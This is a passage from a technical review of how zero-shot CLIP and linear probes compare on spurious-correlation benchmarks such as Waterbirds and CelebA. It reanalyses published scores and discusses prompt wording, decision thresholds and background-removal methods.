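Both accounts support Radford and colleagues' view that a correlation found only in one benchmark should do zero-shot CLIP little harm. For a correlation common on the web, such as waterbirds with water, Setlur and colleagues predict that errors will be concentrated on birds shown against the wrong background, and that a bird prompt will respond to scenery even when there is no bird. Xue and colleagues predict a smaller drop in accuracy, which shrinks further for subjects that captions describe in detail.

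As an experimenter strengthens the correlation in the training data, the probe's accuracy on exceptions should fall while the zero-shot score stays fixed, so the two should cross. With the numbers in the table and fully detailed captions, they cross at a correlation strength of about 71%, above which the prompt does better on exceptions. With less detailed captions, the crossing moves towards stronger correlations, and with the 16% figure from Setlur and colleagues, the probe still does better at a correlation strength of 95%. Under either theory, a probe trained on data without the correlation should do better than the prompt, as long as the encoder has kept the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can use.

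## Published side-by-side results on the standard benchmarks

At the 95% correlation strength of Waterbirds, the theories give conflicting predictions about whether a linear probe or zero-shot CLIP should do better on birds shown against the wrong background. Five papers report results from running both classifiers on the same frozen encoders.

Zhang and Ré tested OpenAI's CLIP models on seven image benchmarks, and Setlur and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds and CelebA. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, used Waterbirds to argue that CLIP's image embeddings are a better source of classifier weights than its text embeddings. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, proposed a way to train probes to treat groups equally, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* proposed a way to retrain the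 encoder. Each of the five papers introduces its own method and includes zero-shot CLIP and an ordinary linear probe as baselines. Most describe the probe's training only briefly, which makes some of the disagreements below hard to resolve.

### Waterbirds

ResNets and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and ViT stands for Vision Transformer. SigLIP 2 is a newer model similar to CLIP but trained with a different contrastive loss. "LAION" marks CLIP weights trained on an open collection of web images instead of OpenAI's collection. All scores are percentages.

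| Encoder | Source | Zero-shot, worst group | Probe, worst group | Zero-shot, average | Probe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 36.6 | 7.9 | 92.2 | 93.5 |
| ResNet, size not stated | Dai and Joshi | 36.1 | 61.4 | 92.9 | 96.6 |
| ResNet-101 | Zhu and colleagues | 33.6 | 62.9 | 90.0 | 96.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | Zhu and colleagues | 47.0 | 56.8 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Zhu and colleagues | 34.0 | 66.5 | 88.1 | 96.4 |
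| ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | 25.7 | 65.9 | 87.3 | 97.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | Dai and Joshi | 35.7 | 72.3 | 90.4 | 97.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Setlur and colleagues | 59.4 | 70.7 | 92.0 | 98.8 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 51.3 | 61.6 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| ConvNeXt, LAION | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 47.2 | 57.1 | 75.3 | 81.5 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 50.9 | 67.4 | 72.4 | 83.6 |

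The probe has higher worst-group accuracy in ten of the eleven pairs, by 10 to 40 points. Sampling error on a group of 642 birds is about two points, so chance does not explain these differences. The eleven pairs are not independent tests, though. For the three encoders credited to Zhu and colleagues, the zero-shot scores match Zhang and Ré's to the decimal, so probably only the probe scores are new. Zhu and colleagues also list probe scores for ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17. These scores match Zhang and Ré's too and are probably copies, so the tables count them once.

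The averages in the last three rows are lower because *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* uses test sets with equal numbers of images in all four groups. The other papers must weight the groups by their share of the training set. For example, Zhang and Ré's ViT-L/14 probe gets 34.1% of its worst group wrong. Even if that is one of the smaller groups, with 642 of the 5,794 test images, and every other image is right, the percentage of all test images classified correctly is at most 96.2%, below the reported average of 97.6%. The same check rules out an average over all test images for the probes in the other three papers.

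With those weights, every zero-shot average in the first eight rows is below the 95.0% that a classifier using only the background would score. The zero-shot classifiers therefore also mislabel many birds in their usual surroundings, where the background should help.

The ViT-L/14 probe probably relies less on the background here than the prompt does, but the published average and worst-group accuracies alone don't prove it. The other groups' accuracies aren't published, but the average limits what they can be. If the probe's worst group is waterbirds on land, its average of 97.6% is possible only if it classifies at least 91% of waterbirds on water correctly. Changing the background would then lower its accuracy on waterbirds by at least 25 points. If the worst group is landbirds on water, the same calculation gives a drop of at least 32 points for landbirds. In either case, the probe clearly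 still depends on the background. The drop can't exceed 34 points in either class, because no group scores below 65.9%. For the prompt on the same encoder, the corresponding lower and upper limits are about 20 and 74 points.

### Other benchmarks

Several other benchmarks also pair each class with a context. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. BAR has six actions, each tied to a place, such as climbing on a rock wall or vaulting against the sky. Its test images show the actions in other places. Zhu and colleagues moved 5% of those test images into the training set. The COCO gender task in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* has women in kitchens and men on construction sites in 95% of its training images.

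The remaining benchmarks group images by subcategory, source or region, rather than by a context that predicts the label. In Living-17 and Nonliving-26, the classes are broad ImageNet categories and the groups are narrower categories within them. For example, gibbons and gorillas are two groups of the class "ape". CIFAR-10.02 and CIFAR-10.001 combine small pictures of the same ten kinds of object from two collections, and the pictures of a class that come from the same collection form a group. FMoW-WILDS has satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, grouped by region of the world. The scores for Nonliving-26, CIFAR-10.001 and FMoW-WILDS come from Zhang and Ré's extended results.

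| Benchmark | Encoder | Source | Zero-shot, worst group | Probe, worst group | Zero-shot, average | Probe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 74.0 | 11.9 | 81.9 | 94.7 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | 62.1 | 28.3 | 71.9 | 94.7 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | Setlur and colleagues | 77.7 | 54.8 | 81.1 | 95.0 |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues | 86.2 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
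| MetaShift | ViT-L/14 | Zhu and colleagues | 93.2 | 84.6 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| BAR | ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues | 74.4 | 54.9 | – | – |
| BAR | ViT-L/14 | Zhu and colleagues | 81.7 | 89.0 | – | – |
| COCO gender | ViT-B/16, LAION | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 48.3 | 23.4 | 71.4 | 57.3 |
| COCO gender | SigLIP 2 | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 64.2 | 32.3 | 71.3 | 58.9 |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 6.0 | 53.3 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
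| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | 4.0 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 98.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 6.0 | 32.0 | 72.3 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 39.1 | 51.3 | 69.9 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | 72.0 | 87.5 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 31.4 | 44.0 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| FMoW-WILDS | ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 10.5 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 24.1 |

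The linear probe has higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP in all seven pairs of results where the groups do not predict the label. Zero-shot CLIP has higher worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine pairs where they do. Waterbirds is the exception among the benchmarks with a spurious correlation, so a conclusion drawn from it alone would be misleading.

A likely reason is that the Waterbirds classes are hard to name. "Waterbird" and "landbird" are collections of species grouped for the benchmark, and some of the labels are wrong. A probe can learn such a category from examples, but a prompt depends on how the text encoder represents the word. CLIP's training data certainly includes many captions that mention cats and dogs, and its prompts for them average 95% or more on MetaShift.

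The Living-17 results support this explanation. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies only 4 to 6% of the images in its worst subcategory there. When Zhang and Ré put the subcategory names in the prompts, worst-subcategory accuracy rose to 30% for ResNet-50 and 48% for ViT-L/14. On Nonliving-26 it rose from 6% to 56%, well above the probe's 32%. Much of the probe's advantage on these two benchmarks therefore comes from the poor wording of the original prompts, and is little evidence about the effect of backgrounds.

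Zhang and Ré suggest that probes help on Living-17 because its training data are balanced, with 1,076 images in the largest group and 1,009 in the smallest. Those counts should be treated with caution, because they also describe adding only 5% of the images from some of the narrower categories, which should leave those categories small. Balance also fails to explain the probe's advantage on CIFAR-10.02, where the largest group has 4,039 images and the smallest has 431. In both benchmarks, knowing an image's group does not help predict its class. In CIFAR-10.02, for example, knowing which collection an image came from does not make it more likely to be an aeroplane, so using that information would not help the probe during training.

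Two of the prompt's wins over the probe are weaker evidence than the scores suggest. On MetaShift, the prompt's 86.2% and the probe's 75.4% equal 56 and 49 out of 65, and most of the other ResNet-50 scores on that benchmark are also whole numbers out of 65. The worst group therefore probably has 65 photographs, and the two scores differ by only seven of them. On COCO gender, an automated procedure that included zero-shot classification supplied the gender labels, which may favour the prompt. Still, the probe's averages of 57% and 59% on a balanced test set are close to the 50% that a background-only classifier would get, so this probe must be relying heavily on the background.

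### Why the average rises while the worst group falls

The probe's average accuracy is higher than zero-shot CLIP's in all eleven Waterbirds pairs and in all but three of the other fourteen pairs with averages. The exceptions are the two COCO gender pairs and MetaShift with ResNet-50, where it is one point lower. On CelebA, the probe's average accuracy is 13 to 23 points higher, but its worst-group accuracy is 23 to 62 points lower.

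Part of the reason is the context itself, since most of these averages are taken over data that resemble the training set. The other part is the class frequencies, which an ordinary probe learns along with everything else. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds it tries to fit on CelebA are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid u)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid u)} = \log\frac{p(u\mid\text{blond})}{p(u\mid\text{not blond})} + \log\frac{24{,}267}{138{,}503}.$$

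The last term is about −1.74, so the probe predicts "blond" only when the embedding is at least 5.7 times as likely for blond people as for everyone else. The corresponding factor on Waterbirds is 3.3. The zero-shot classifier receives no information about how rare blond hair is in CelebA, so it has no basis for this adjustment.

The scores confirm that the two classifiers have very different thresholds for "blond". Zhang and Ré's prompt for ViT-L/14 has an average accuracy of 71.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.1%. Blond people make up 13% of the test set, so errors on them account for at most 5 of the 28 points the prompt loses. The other 23 points must come from people who are not blond, so the prompt mislabels at least 26% of them as blond. The probe averages 94.7%, so it mislabels at most about 6% of them. A classifier that labels people blond as often as the prompt does will get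 many blond men right even if it relies on gender.

A threshold alone can't explain the probe's low accuracy on blond men, because it would affect both sexes. With an average accuracy of 94.7% and only 28.3% of blond men classified correctly, the probe must classify at least 62% of blond women correctly, a difference of at least 34 points. For the ResNet-50 probe, the difference is at least 51 points. The probe's predictions must therefore also depend on gender or on something that goes with it, such as hair length.

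For the prompt, the same arithmetic gives no useful lower limit, and its worst group may not be blond men. The CelebA pairs therefore show that the prompt's errors are spread more evenly across groups, but not how much it relies on gender. Zhang and Ré also tried WiSE-FT, which mixes the outputs of the probe and the prompt. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 85.6% with ResNet-50 and 80.0% with ViT-L/14, higher than either classifier alone. This would be expected if the probe predicts "blond" too rarely and the prompt predicts it too often.

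### The same encoder with different scores

The papers overlap on two encoders, assuming that Dai and Joshi's ResNet is the ResNet-50. The assumption is reasonable, since its zero-shot scores are within a point of Zhang and Ré's. The worst-group accuracies are:

| Benchmark and encoder | Classifier | Zhang and Ré | Zhu and colleagues | Dai and Joshi | Setlur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
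| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | zero-shot | 36.6 | 54.2 | 36.1 | – |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | probe | 7.9 | same | 61.4 | – |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | zero-shot | 25.7 | 26.5 | 35.7 | 59.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | probe | 65.9 | same | 72.3 | 70.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | zero-shot | 74.0 | 55.0 | – | – |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | probe | 11.9 | same | 38.9 | – |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | zero-shot | 62.1 | 27.0 | – | 77.7 |
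| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | probe | 28.3 | same | 47.2 | 54.8 |

Two of the four comparisons give the same result whichever published scores one uses. Every probe score is higher than every zero-shot score on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, and the reverse is true on CelebA with ResNet-50. The other two depend on which scores one compares. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, Zhu and colleagues' prompt scores 27.0%, no better than any of the three probes, while Setlur and colleagues' prompt beats all three. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the result depends on which probe score one uses.

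Worst-group accuracy does not depend on how the averages are weighted. If these papers used the standard test sets, the choice of test images cannot explain differences of 30 or 50 points.

### Prompt wording and the ViT-L/14 zero-shot scores

The documented prompts differ in wording. Zhang and Ré used "This is a picture of a waterbird", Setlur and colleagues used "This is the image of a waterbird", and Dai and Joshi used "a photo of a waterbird". Zhu and colleagues give "a photo of a waterbird.", with a full stop, as an example.

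Wording can matter this much because it moves the zero-shot classifier's threshold as well as its direction. Let $d = \hat v_{\text{water}} - \hat v_{\text{land}}$ be the difference between the two prompt embeddings, and let $\mu$ be the mean embedding of the images. Then

$$d^\top u = d^\top \mu + d^\top (u - \mu).$$

The first term is the same for every image, so it acts as an offset that nobody chose. It would vanish if image embeddings were centred on zero, but *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* notes that natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the embedding space, so $\mu$ is far from zero. A small change of wording can change $d^\top\mu$ enough to move many images from one class to the other.

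The decimals in the published scores suggest that this happened on Waterbirds. Dai and Joshi's 35.67% matches 229 of the 642 birds in a waterbird group, but no whole number of the 2,255 birds in a landbird group. Setlur and colleagues' 59.38% matches 1,339 of 2,255 but no whole number out of 642, and their scores for the other three kinds of prompt also fit 2,255. If both papers used the standard test set, Dai and Joshi's prompts do worst on waterbirds, presumably those on land, and Setlur and colleagues' do worst on landbirds, presumably those on water. CLIP would then be predicting "waterbird" more readily with Setlur and colleagues' prompts, and their higher score may reflect a better-placed threshold rather than less use of the background.

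Comparisons within a single paper, where the encoder and code stay the same, also show the effect of prompt wording. Zhu and colleagues added the group to the prompt, as in "a photo of a waterbird on land". With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 27.0% to 66.9%, while average accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.1%. On Waterbirds, the same change made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 and lowered it from 54.2% to 46.4% with ResNet-50. Zhang and Ré made a similar change on Waterbirds, and their ResNet-50 score rose from 36.6% to 55.9%. Wording alone can change a worst-group score by 40 points, but the direction of the change isn't predictable.

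Prompt wording probably does not explain all of the differences between the published scores. Zhu and colleagues' prompt differs from Dai and Joshi's only by a full stop, if the example in the paper is the prompt they used, yet their score is 9 points lower with ViT-L/14 and 18 points higher with the ResNet. Differences in image preprocessing or model weights could contribute, but neither has been tested. Setlur and colleagues used models from two CLIP releases with different pre-training data, so their ViT-L/14 may not be OpenAI's. They also call it L/16 in one place, but this is probably a slip, since Zhang and Ré's list of publicly available CLIP models does not include an L/16.

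Prompt selection also affects the zero-shot results. Zhang and Ré kept the template with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. That may be why their CelebA prompts have higher worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy than Zhu and colleagues' (62.1% and 71.9% against 27.0% and 85.9% with ViT-L/14). A user without group labels couldn't tell that the first prompt has the better worst-group accuracy, and would probably choose the second for its higher average. The zero-shot advantage on CelebA with this encoder therefore depends partly on group labels, which the term "zero-shot" suggests were not used.

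On Waterbirds, the prompt selection seems to have gone wrong, or the published tables mix two prompts. Zhang and Ré's main results give ResNet-50 a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, but the preprint's extended results give 49.8%, with an average accuracy of 91.0%. WiSE-FT scores 49.8% and 91.0% in both sets of results. Its mixtures include the pure zero-shot classifier, and the preprint notes that no mixture beat zero-shot on Waterbirds, so 49.8% is very likely a real zero-shot score from a different prompt. If that prompt was among the candidates, selecting by worst-group accuracy should have favored it over the one that scored 36.6%. The main comparison for this encoder may therefore understate zero-shot worst-group accuracy by 13 points.

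### The ResNet-50 probe

The zero-shot prompt beats the probe on Waterbirds in only one row, where the probe scores 7.9%. That score looks like an artefact of training, because probes on the four other OpenAI encoders score from 56.8% to 65.9% or higher, and Dai and Joshi's ResNet probe reaches 61.4%. Zhang and Ré also got 60.8% from the same ResNet-50 embeddings by training an adapter, a small nonlinear network, on the same average loss. The embeddings therefore contain the information needed to do better, though the adapter result alone does not show that a linear classifier can use it.

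This probe's average accuracy is also low, at 93.5%, compared with the 95.0% achievable from the background alone. If its worst group is waterbirds on land, it must still classify at least 75% of waterbirds on water correctly to reach that average. Changing the background from water to land would then lower its accuracy on waterbirds by at least 67 points. The probe has therefore learned to rely on the background, and a badly placed threshold cannot be the whole problem.

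The training settings suggest a possible cause. Zhang and Ré used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 images for at most 100 passes through the data, or about 3,800 steps. They tried learning rates of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$, and the largest worked best on every benchmark, so a still larger one might have been better. At these settings, the weight penalty would shrink the weights by only about 0.2% over the whole run, so they stayed small because training was short.

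Stopping training too early could hurt ResNet-50 but not ViT-L/14, which had the same settings, if the ResNet-50 embeddings are much shorter. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the length of the embeddings, and the scores are the weights multiplied by the embeddings again, so the scores change in proportion to the squared length. An encoder whose embeddings are half as long therefore needs four times as many steps to get equally far. Gradient descent also makes the fastest progress along high-variance directions, so a probe stopped early would depend mainly on those. If the background varies more than the bird does, that probe would rely most on the background.

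This is a conjecture, and two results count against it. Dai and Joshi trained their probe for only one pass through the data and got 61.4%. A larger learning rate, smaller batches or a different optimiser could explain that, but the paper does not give those details. On CelebA, which is much bigger, Zhang and Ré's settings allow about 64,000 steps, yet the ResNet-50 probe still classifies only 11.9% of blond men correctly, compared with 38.9% for Dai and Joshi's. Too little training could explain both results only if learning was extremely slow. Refitting the probe with larger learning rates until the loss stops falling would take little compute and show whether the conjecture is right.

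The other possible explanations are weaker. Tuning on group-labelled validation data cannot explain a low score, because Zhang and Ré chose both the settings and the stopping point to maximize worst-group accuracy and still reported the lowest scores. The missing offset is not a convincing cause either, because image embeddings share a large common component, and a probe can use its weight on that component in place of an offset.

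Class weighting could matter more. None of the five papers mentions it for the ordinary probe, but standard software offers it as an option. On CelebA it would offset the 5.7-to-1 imbalance against "blond" and so raise the score on blond men. But if Dai and Joshi or Setlur and colleagues had used it, their averages should have dropped, and at 94.8 to 95.3% they are slightly higher than Zhang and Ré's. Differences in how thoroughly the probes were trained fit these results better, because a better-trained probe can raise both the average and the score on blond men.

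### Which attribute is the label on CelebA

Setlur and colleagues describe the label in their CelebA task as gender. If that is correct, their results (77.7% for the prompt and 54.8% for the probe) would come from a different experiment from everyone else's, because their classifiers would be predicting a different label, though on the same four groups.

The description appears to be reversed, and the label was probably hair colour after all. Their probe averages 95.0%, very close to the 94.7 to 95.3% of the hair-colour probes in the other papers. Their prompts for the supposed spurious attribute average 99.2%. If that attribute were hair colour, prompts with no training would beat probes trained on more than 160,000 labelled faces by over four points. Gender is a much more plausible target. Their comparison also includes 84.6% and 90.4% for Zhang and Ré's adapter, exactly the worst-group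 and average scores Zhang and Ré obtained for hair colour with ViT-L/14.

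## Experiments that change the correlation or remove the background

The published comparisons use different images, encoders, prompts and training, so they cannot explain why a probe does better than zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds but worse on CelebA. When images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, an experimenter can change how often each bird appears on each background, or remove the background, while keeping the encoder and prompts the same.

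### Raising the correlation from 95% to 100%

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* fits probes to training sets with correlation strengths of 95% and 100%. It tests both probes on the same images, with half of each class on each background.

| Task | Encoder | Zero-shot, worst group | Probe at 95%, worst group | Probe at 100%, worst group | Probe at 100%, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3 | 61.6 | 24.5 | 62.4 |
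| Waterbirds | CLIP ConvNeXt | 47.2 | 57.1 | 31.3 | 63.3 |
| Waterbirds | SigLIP 2 | 50.9 | 67.4 | 21.9 | 63.2 |
| COCO gender | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 5.3 | 49.6 |
| COCO gender | SigLIP 2 | 64.2 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 51.4 |

On Waterbirds, with all three encoders, the linear probe is 10 to 17 points ahead of zero-shot CLIP at 95% correlation and 16 to 29 points behind it at 100%. Theory predicted such a reversal, which here occurs somewhere between the two correlation strengths.

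The zero-shot classifier needs only one column because it never uses the training set. However, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports zero-shot scores of 41.6% on Waterbirds with a 95% correlation and 47.9% with a 100% correlation. The two versions must differ in something besides the training set, most likely the test images. In the same comparison, a CLIP model fine-tuned on the benchmark falls from 70.2% to 48.8%. If the second test set is easier, as the zero-shot scores suggest, the stronger correlation may have lowered the fine-tuned model's score by more than those 21 points.

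The increase of five percentage points removes all 240 birds on the wrong background from the standard Waterbirds training set. These are the only training images in which the background points to the wrong label. Without them, a classifier that uses only the background can fit the labels as well as one that uses only the bird. What the probe learns then depends on the embeddings and the training procedure, and the argument of Holstege and colleagues suggests that it will favour the background if the background varies more than the bird does. The Waterbirds probes average 62 or 63%, while a classifier that used only the background would average 50%, so the probes still use the bird to some extent.

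Unlike an ordinary probe's loss, the loss for these probes gives more weight to the rarer class. This offsets the scarcity of waterbirds but uses no information about backgrounds. The pre-training data also seem to matter little when the correlation is 100%. Probes on four ViT-B/16 encoders, each pre-trained on a different image collection, classify only 20 to 22% of their worst group correctly. The LAION encoder scores 19.6% in that comparison and 24.5% in the table above, so differences of a few points between encoders mean little.

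The zero-shot score does not change with the training set, but it depends on the background. In a separate test with the same CLIP encoder, which also averaged 40 prompt templates for each class, zero-shot accuracy is 76% on landbirds and 68% on waterbirds. Each figure is the average of two equally large groups, one on each background. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, at 51.3%, then waterbirds on water must be near 85%, and changing the background from water to land lowers accuracy by about 33 points. If landbirds on water are the worst group instead, landbirds on land must be at almost 100%, and the drop between backgrounds is even larger.

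### Why the gender probe already fails at 95%

On the COCO gender task, the probe is 25 to 32 points behind the prompt even at 95% correlation, so correlation strength alone does not determine which classifier does better. The number of exceptions doesn't explain the difference from Waterbirds either. The COCO training set has 3,000 men and 3,000 women, so about 300 of them appear in the setting that usually goes with the other sex, compared with 240 exceptions in Waterbirds.

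A likelier cause is that these people are harder to classify than the birds. The MS-COCO dataset labels people only as "person", so Zaazou and Thomas cut each person out, placed the cutout on plain grey and used a large zero-shot CLIP model to classify it as "man" or "woman". They dropped the cutouts the model was least or most confident about and sampled the rest evenly across confidence levels, which left many ambiguous ones. They then pasted the cutouts onto images of kitchens or construction sites.

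The Bayes' rule model from the theory section shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a classifier using only the core feature is right with probability $\Phi(q)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At correlation strength $p$, the classifier with the best average accuracy then gets this share of the exceptions right:

$$\Phi\left(q - \frac{1}{2q}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

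Deep feature reweighting, a correction that trains on group-balanced data, averages 93.4% on Waterbirds with CLIP ViT-B/16 but only 74.2% on COCO gender. If these averages approximate the accuracy achievable from the core feature alone, the formula gives 70% accuracy on the exceptions for Waterbirds and 5% for COCO gender. The actual worst-group accuracies are 62% and 23%. The formula is crude, and the two averages probably come from fine-tuned versions of the encoder, but it correctly predicts that the same 95% correlation lowers worst-group accuracy far more when the encoder represents the class less clearly.

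The labels may also favour the prompt. The labelling model and the CLIP model under test were both trained on LAION captions, so they may make the same mistakes, and the prompt's mistakes would then be scored as correct. However, a probe can learn those mistakes from its training labels, and the prompt beats the probe by an even wider margin with SigLIP 2, which was trained on other data. Shared mistakes could explain a few points of the gap, but hardly 25 or more.

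### Erasing the background

Dai and Joshi used the bird masks supplied with Waterbirds to erase the background of each image, then tested zero-shot CLIP with three image encoders. Accuracy rose on both minority groups, fell on waterbirds on water, and changed relatively little on landbirds on land. A threshold shift would instead have raised accuracy on one minority group and lowered it on the other, because it makes "waterbird" a more common answer in every group or a less common one. The zero-shot classifier must therefore have been using the background.

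The ordinary probe's worst-group accuracy also rose, from 72.3% to 91.1% with ViT-L/14 and from 61.4% to 87.2% with the ResNet, while its average accuracy fell by less than half a point. The background had therefore added almost nothing to the probe's average accuracy and had lowered its worst-group accuracy by 19 to 26 points.

Dai and Joshi do not state whether they also erased the backgrounds of the training images. If they did, the result shows how well a probe can learn to classify the birds when there is no scenery. If they erased only the test backgrounds, it shows that a probe trained on biased images had already learned to recognise the birds quite well, but that misleading backgrounds outweighed the bird features in its predictions. Either way, CLIP's embedding contains enough information about the bird for a linear classifier to get about nine in ten images right in every group.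 Some of the remaining errors may come from the mislabelled meadowlarks.

### Subtracting the background from the embedding

Masks are rarely available outside a benchmark, so Dai and Joshi also tried removing the background from the embedding instead of the picture. Let $v$ be the embedding of a bird photograph. They embed $m$ pictures of scenery and make the results the columns of a matrix $B$. Any mixture of these scenery vectors can be written $Bc$ for some list of coefficients $c$, and the mixture closest to $v$ is the one that minimises $\lVert v - Bc \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

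$$B^\top (v - Bc) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = (B^\top B)^{-1} B^\top v.$$

Subtracting that mixture from $v$ leaves

$$v_\perp = v - B (B^\top B)^{-1} B^\top v,$$

which is at right angles to every scenery vector. The classifier then scores $v_\perp$ instead of $v$.

With a single scenery vector $b$ of length one, the effect on a classifier with weights $w$ is easy to see:

$$w^\top v_\perp = w^\top v - (b^\top v)(w^\top b).$$

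The factor $w^\top b$ is the score that the classifier would give to the scenery picture on its own, apart from any offset. The projection therefore subtracts the classifier's own response to the scenery, in proportion to how similar the photograph is to it. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds with one background vector:

| What is projected out | Zero-shot, ViT | Zero-shot, ResNet | Probe, ViT | Probe, ResNet |
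|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 35.7 | 36.1 | 72.3 | 61.4 |
| text for land or water, whichever is correct | 17.5 | 26.6 | – | – |
| text for the correct type of scene | 46.6 | 44.2 | – | – |
| a random picture from Places | 42.7 | 48.3 | 70.1 | 61.8 |
| a random picture of nature | – | – | 77.7 | 62.9 |
| a picture of land or water, whichever is correct | 54.8 | 66.8 | 81.9 | 73.5 |
| a picture of the correct type of scene | 57.9 | 71.3 | 84.3 | 74.3 |
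| the actual background | 55.5 | 75.2 | 88.2 | 79.3 |

The probe does better the more closely the scenery picture resembles the real background. With the actual background projected out, the ViT probe comes within three points of its score on images with the background erased. The projection also removes any part of the bird's representation that lies along the scenery vector, so an exact match would be surprising.

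Most of the methods in these rows require knowing the background of each test image, so they show what the embedding contains but aren't practical to use. Projecting out 20 random nature pictures, which doesn't require that knowledge, raised the ViT probe's worst-group accuracy to 82.4% and lowered its average accuracy from 97.8% to 95.0%. For the ResNet probe, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one point and average accuracy fell by more than six.

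Projecting out text embeddings worked less well than projecting out image embeddings. Projecting out "a photo of land" or the equivalent for water halved the ViT's zero-shot score. More specific scene names (ocean, lake, forest and bamboo forest) raised the score, but by less than pictures of the same types of scene did. Dai and Joshi attribute this to text embeddings carrying associations beyond what the words name, so a vector for water may also encode something about the birds found there.

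The formula suggests a second reason. When $b$ comes from a picture, $w^\top b$ measures the classifier's response to a scene, but when $b$ comes from text and the classifier is zero-shot, it only compares some words with others and may be a poor measure of how the classifier responds to a photograph of a lake. The factor $b^\top v$ is also likely to be small when $b$ comes from text. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate cones, with cosine similarities between them concentrated near zero.

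Results on CelebA show that part of the gain from a projection can come from effectively moving the decision threshold. Dai and Joshi used photographs of bald celebrities as the "background", since these show a face without hair. Projecting out a photograph of a bald person of the matching gender raised the ViT probe's worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 83.9%. But projecting out inputs unrelated to a celebrity's gender also raised it, to 61.7% with the text embedding of a random string of letters and digits and to 58.9% with a picture from Waterbirds. A vector unrelated to the images changes every score by a similar amount, which is much the same as moving the threshold. This can help because the ordinary CelebA probe predicts "blond" too rarely.

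The average fell from 94.8% to 87.6% with the matching bald photograph, which is also consistent with a moved threshold. When the projection removed one bald man and one bald woman together, the worst group scored 79.37%. That percentage does not correspond to a whole number of the test set's 180 blond men or 2,480 blond women, so the worst group was probably no longer blond people, which would mean the probe had gone from missing blond men to calling too many other people blond.

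### The camel prompt and the empty desert

To support their view of text embeddings, Dai and Joshi compared prompts with pictures that lack the thing the prompt names. They collected 800 to 1,000 images for each of eight categories and measured cosine similarities. The prompt "a photo of a camel" was close to pictures of deserts with no camels in them, and "a photo of a cow" was close to pictures of pastures with no cows. The same was true of polar bears and glaciers, and of pandas and bamboo forests. Prompts for the place were also close to pictures of the animal. Between forest and desert pictures, "a photo of a dog" was not comparably closer to one, as expected for an animal with no special tie to either.

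This shows that a class prompt responds to scenery even when no animal is present, at least for animals with a characteristic habitat. The accuracy of the background prompts used by Setlur and colleagues showed only that CLIP encodes scenery.

It is less clear that the text is the source of the problem, because cosine similarity depends on both the text vector and the image vector. The text vector for "camel" may partly encode desert, or the image vector for an empty desert may partly encode camels, which captions of deserts often mention. In Setlur and colleagues' theory, both encoders mix the two. To the extent that the image encoder is responsible, a linear probe starts from the same mixed features as the prompt, although it can weight them differently.

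### Editing a probe's concepts by name

Bhalla and colleagues remove scenery by first translating each image embedding into words. They subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average word embedding from the words, which brings the two cones together, and rescale the results to length one. If $z$ is the resulting image vector and the columns of $C$ are the word vectors, the translation is the list of weights $s$ that solves

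$$\min_{s \ge 0} \; \lVert Cs - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \lVert s \rVert_1 .$$

The vocabulary contains 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases common in LAION captions. The penalty sets almost all the weights to zero, so an image usually becomes a mixture of 5 to 20 concepts. A linear probe can use the concept weights as its inputs, and an editor can see what each input stands for.

On Waterbirds, the translation shows the bias directly. The average weight on "bamboo" is 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds in the training set, but 0.010 and 0.008 in the test set, where the backgrounds are balanced.

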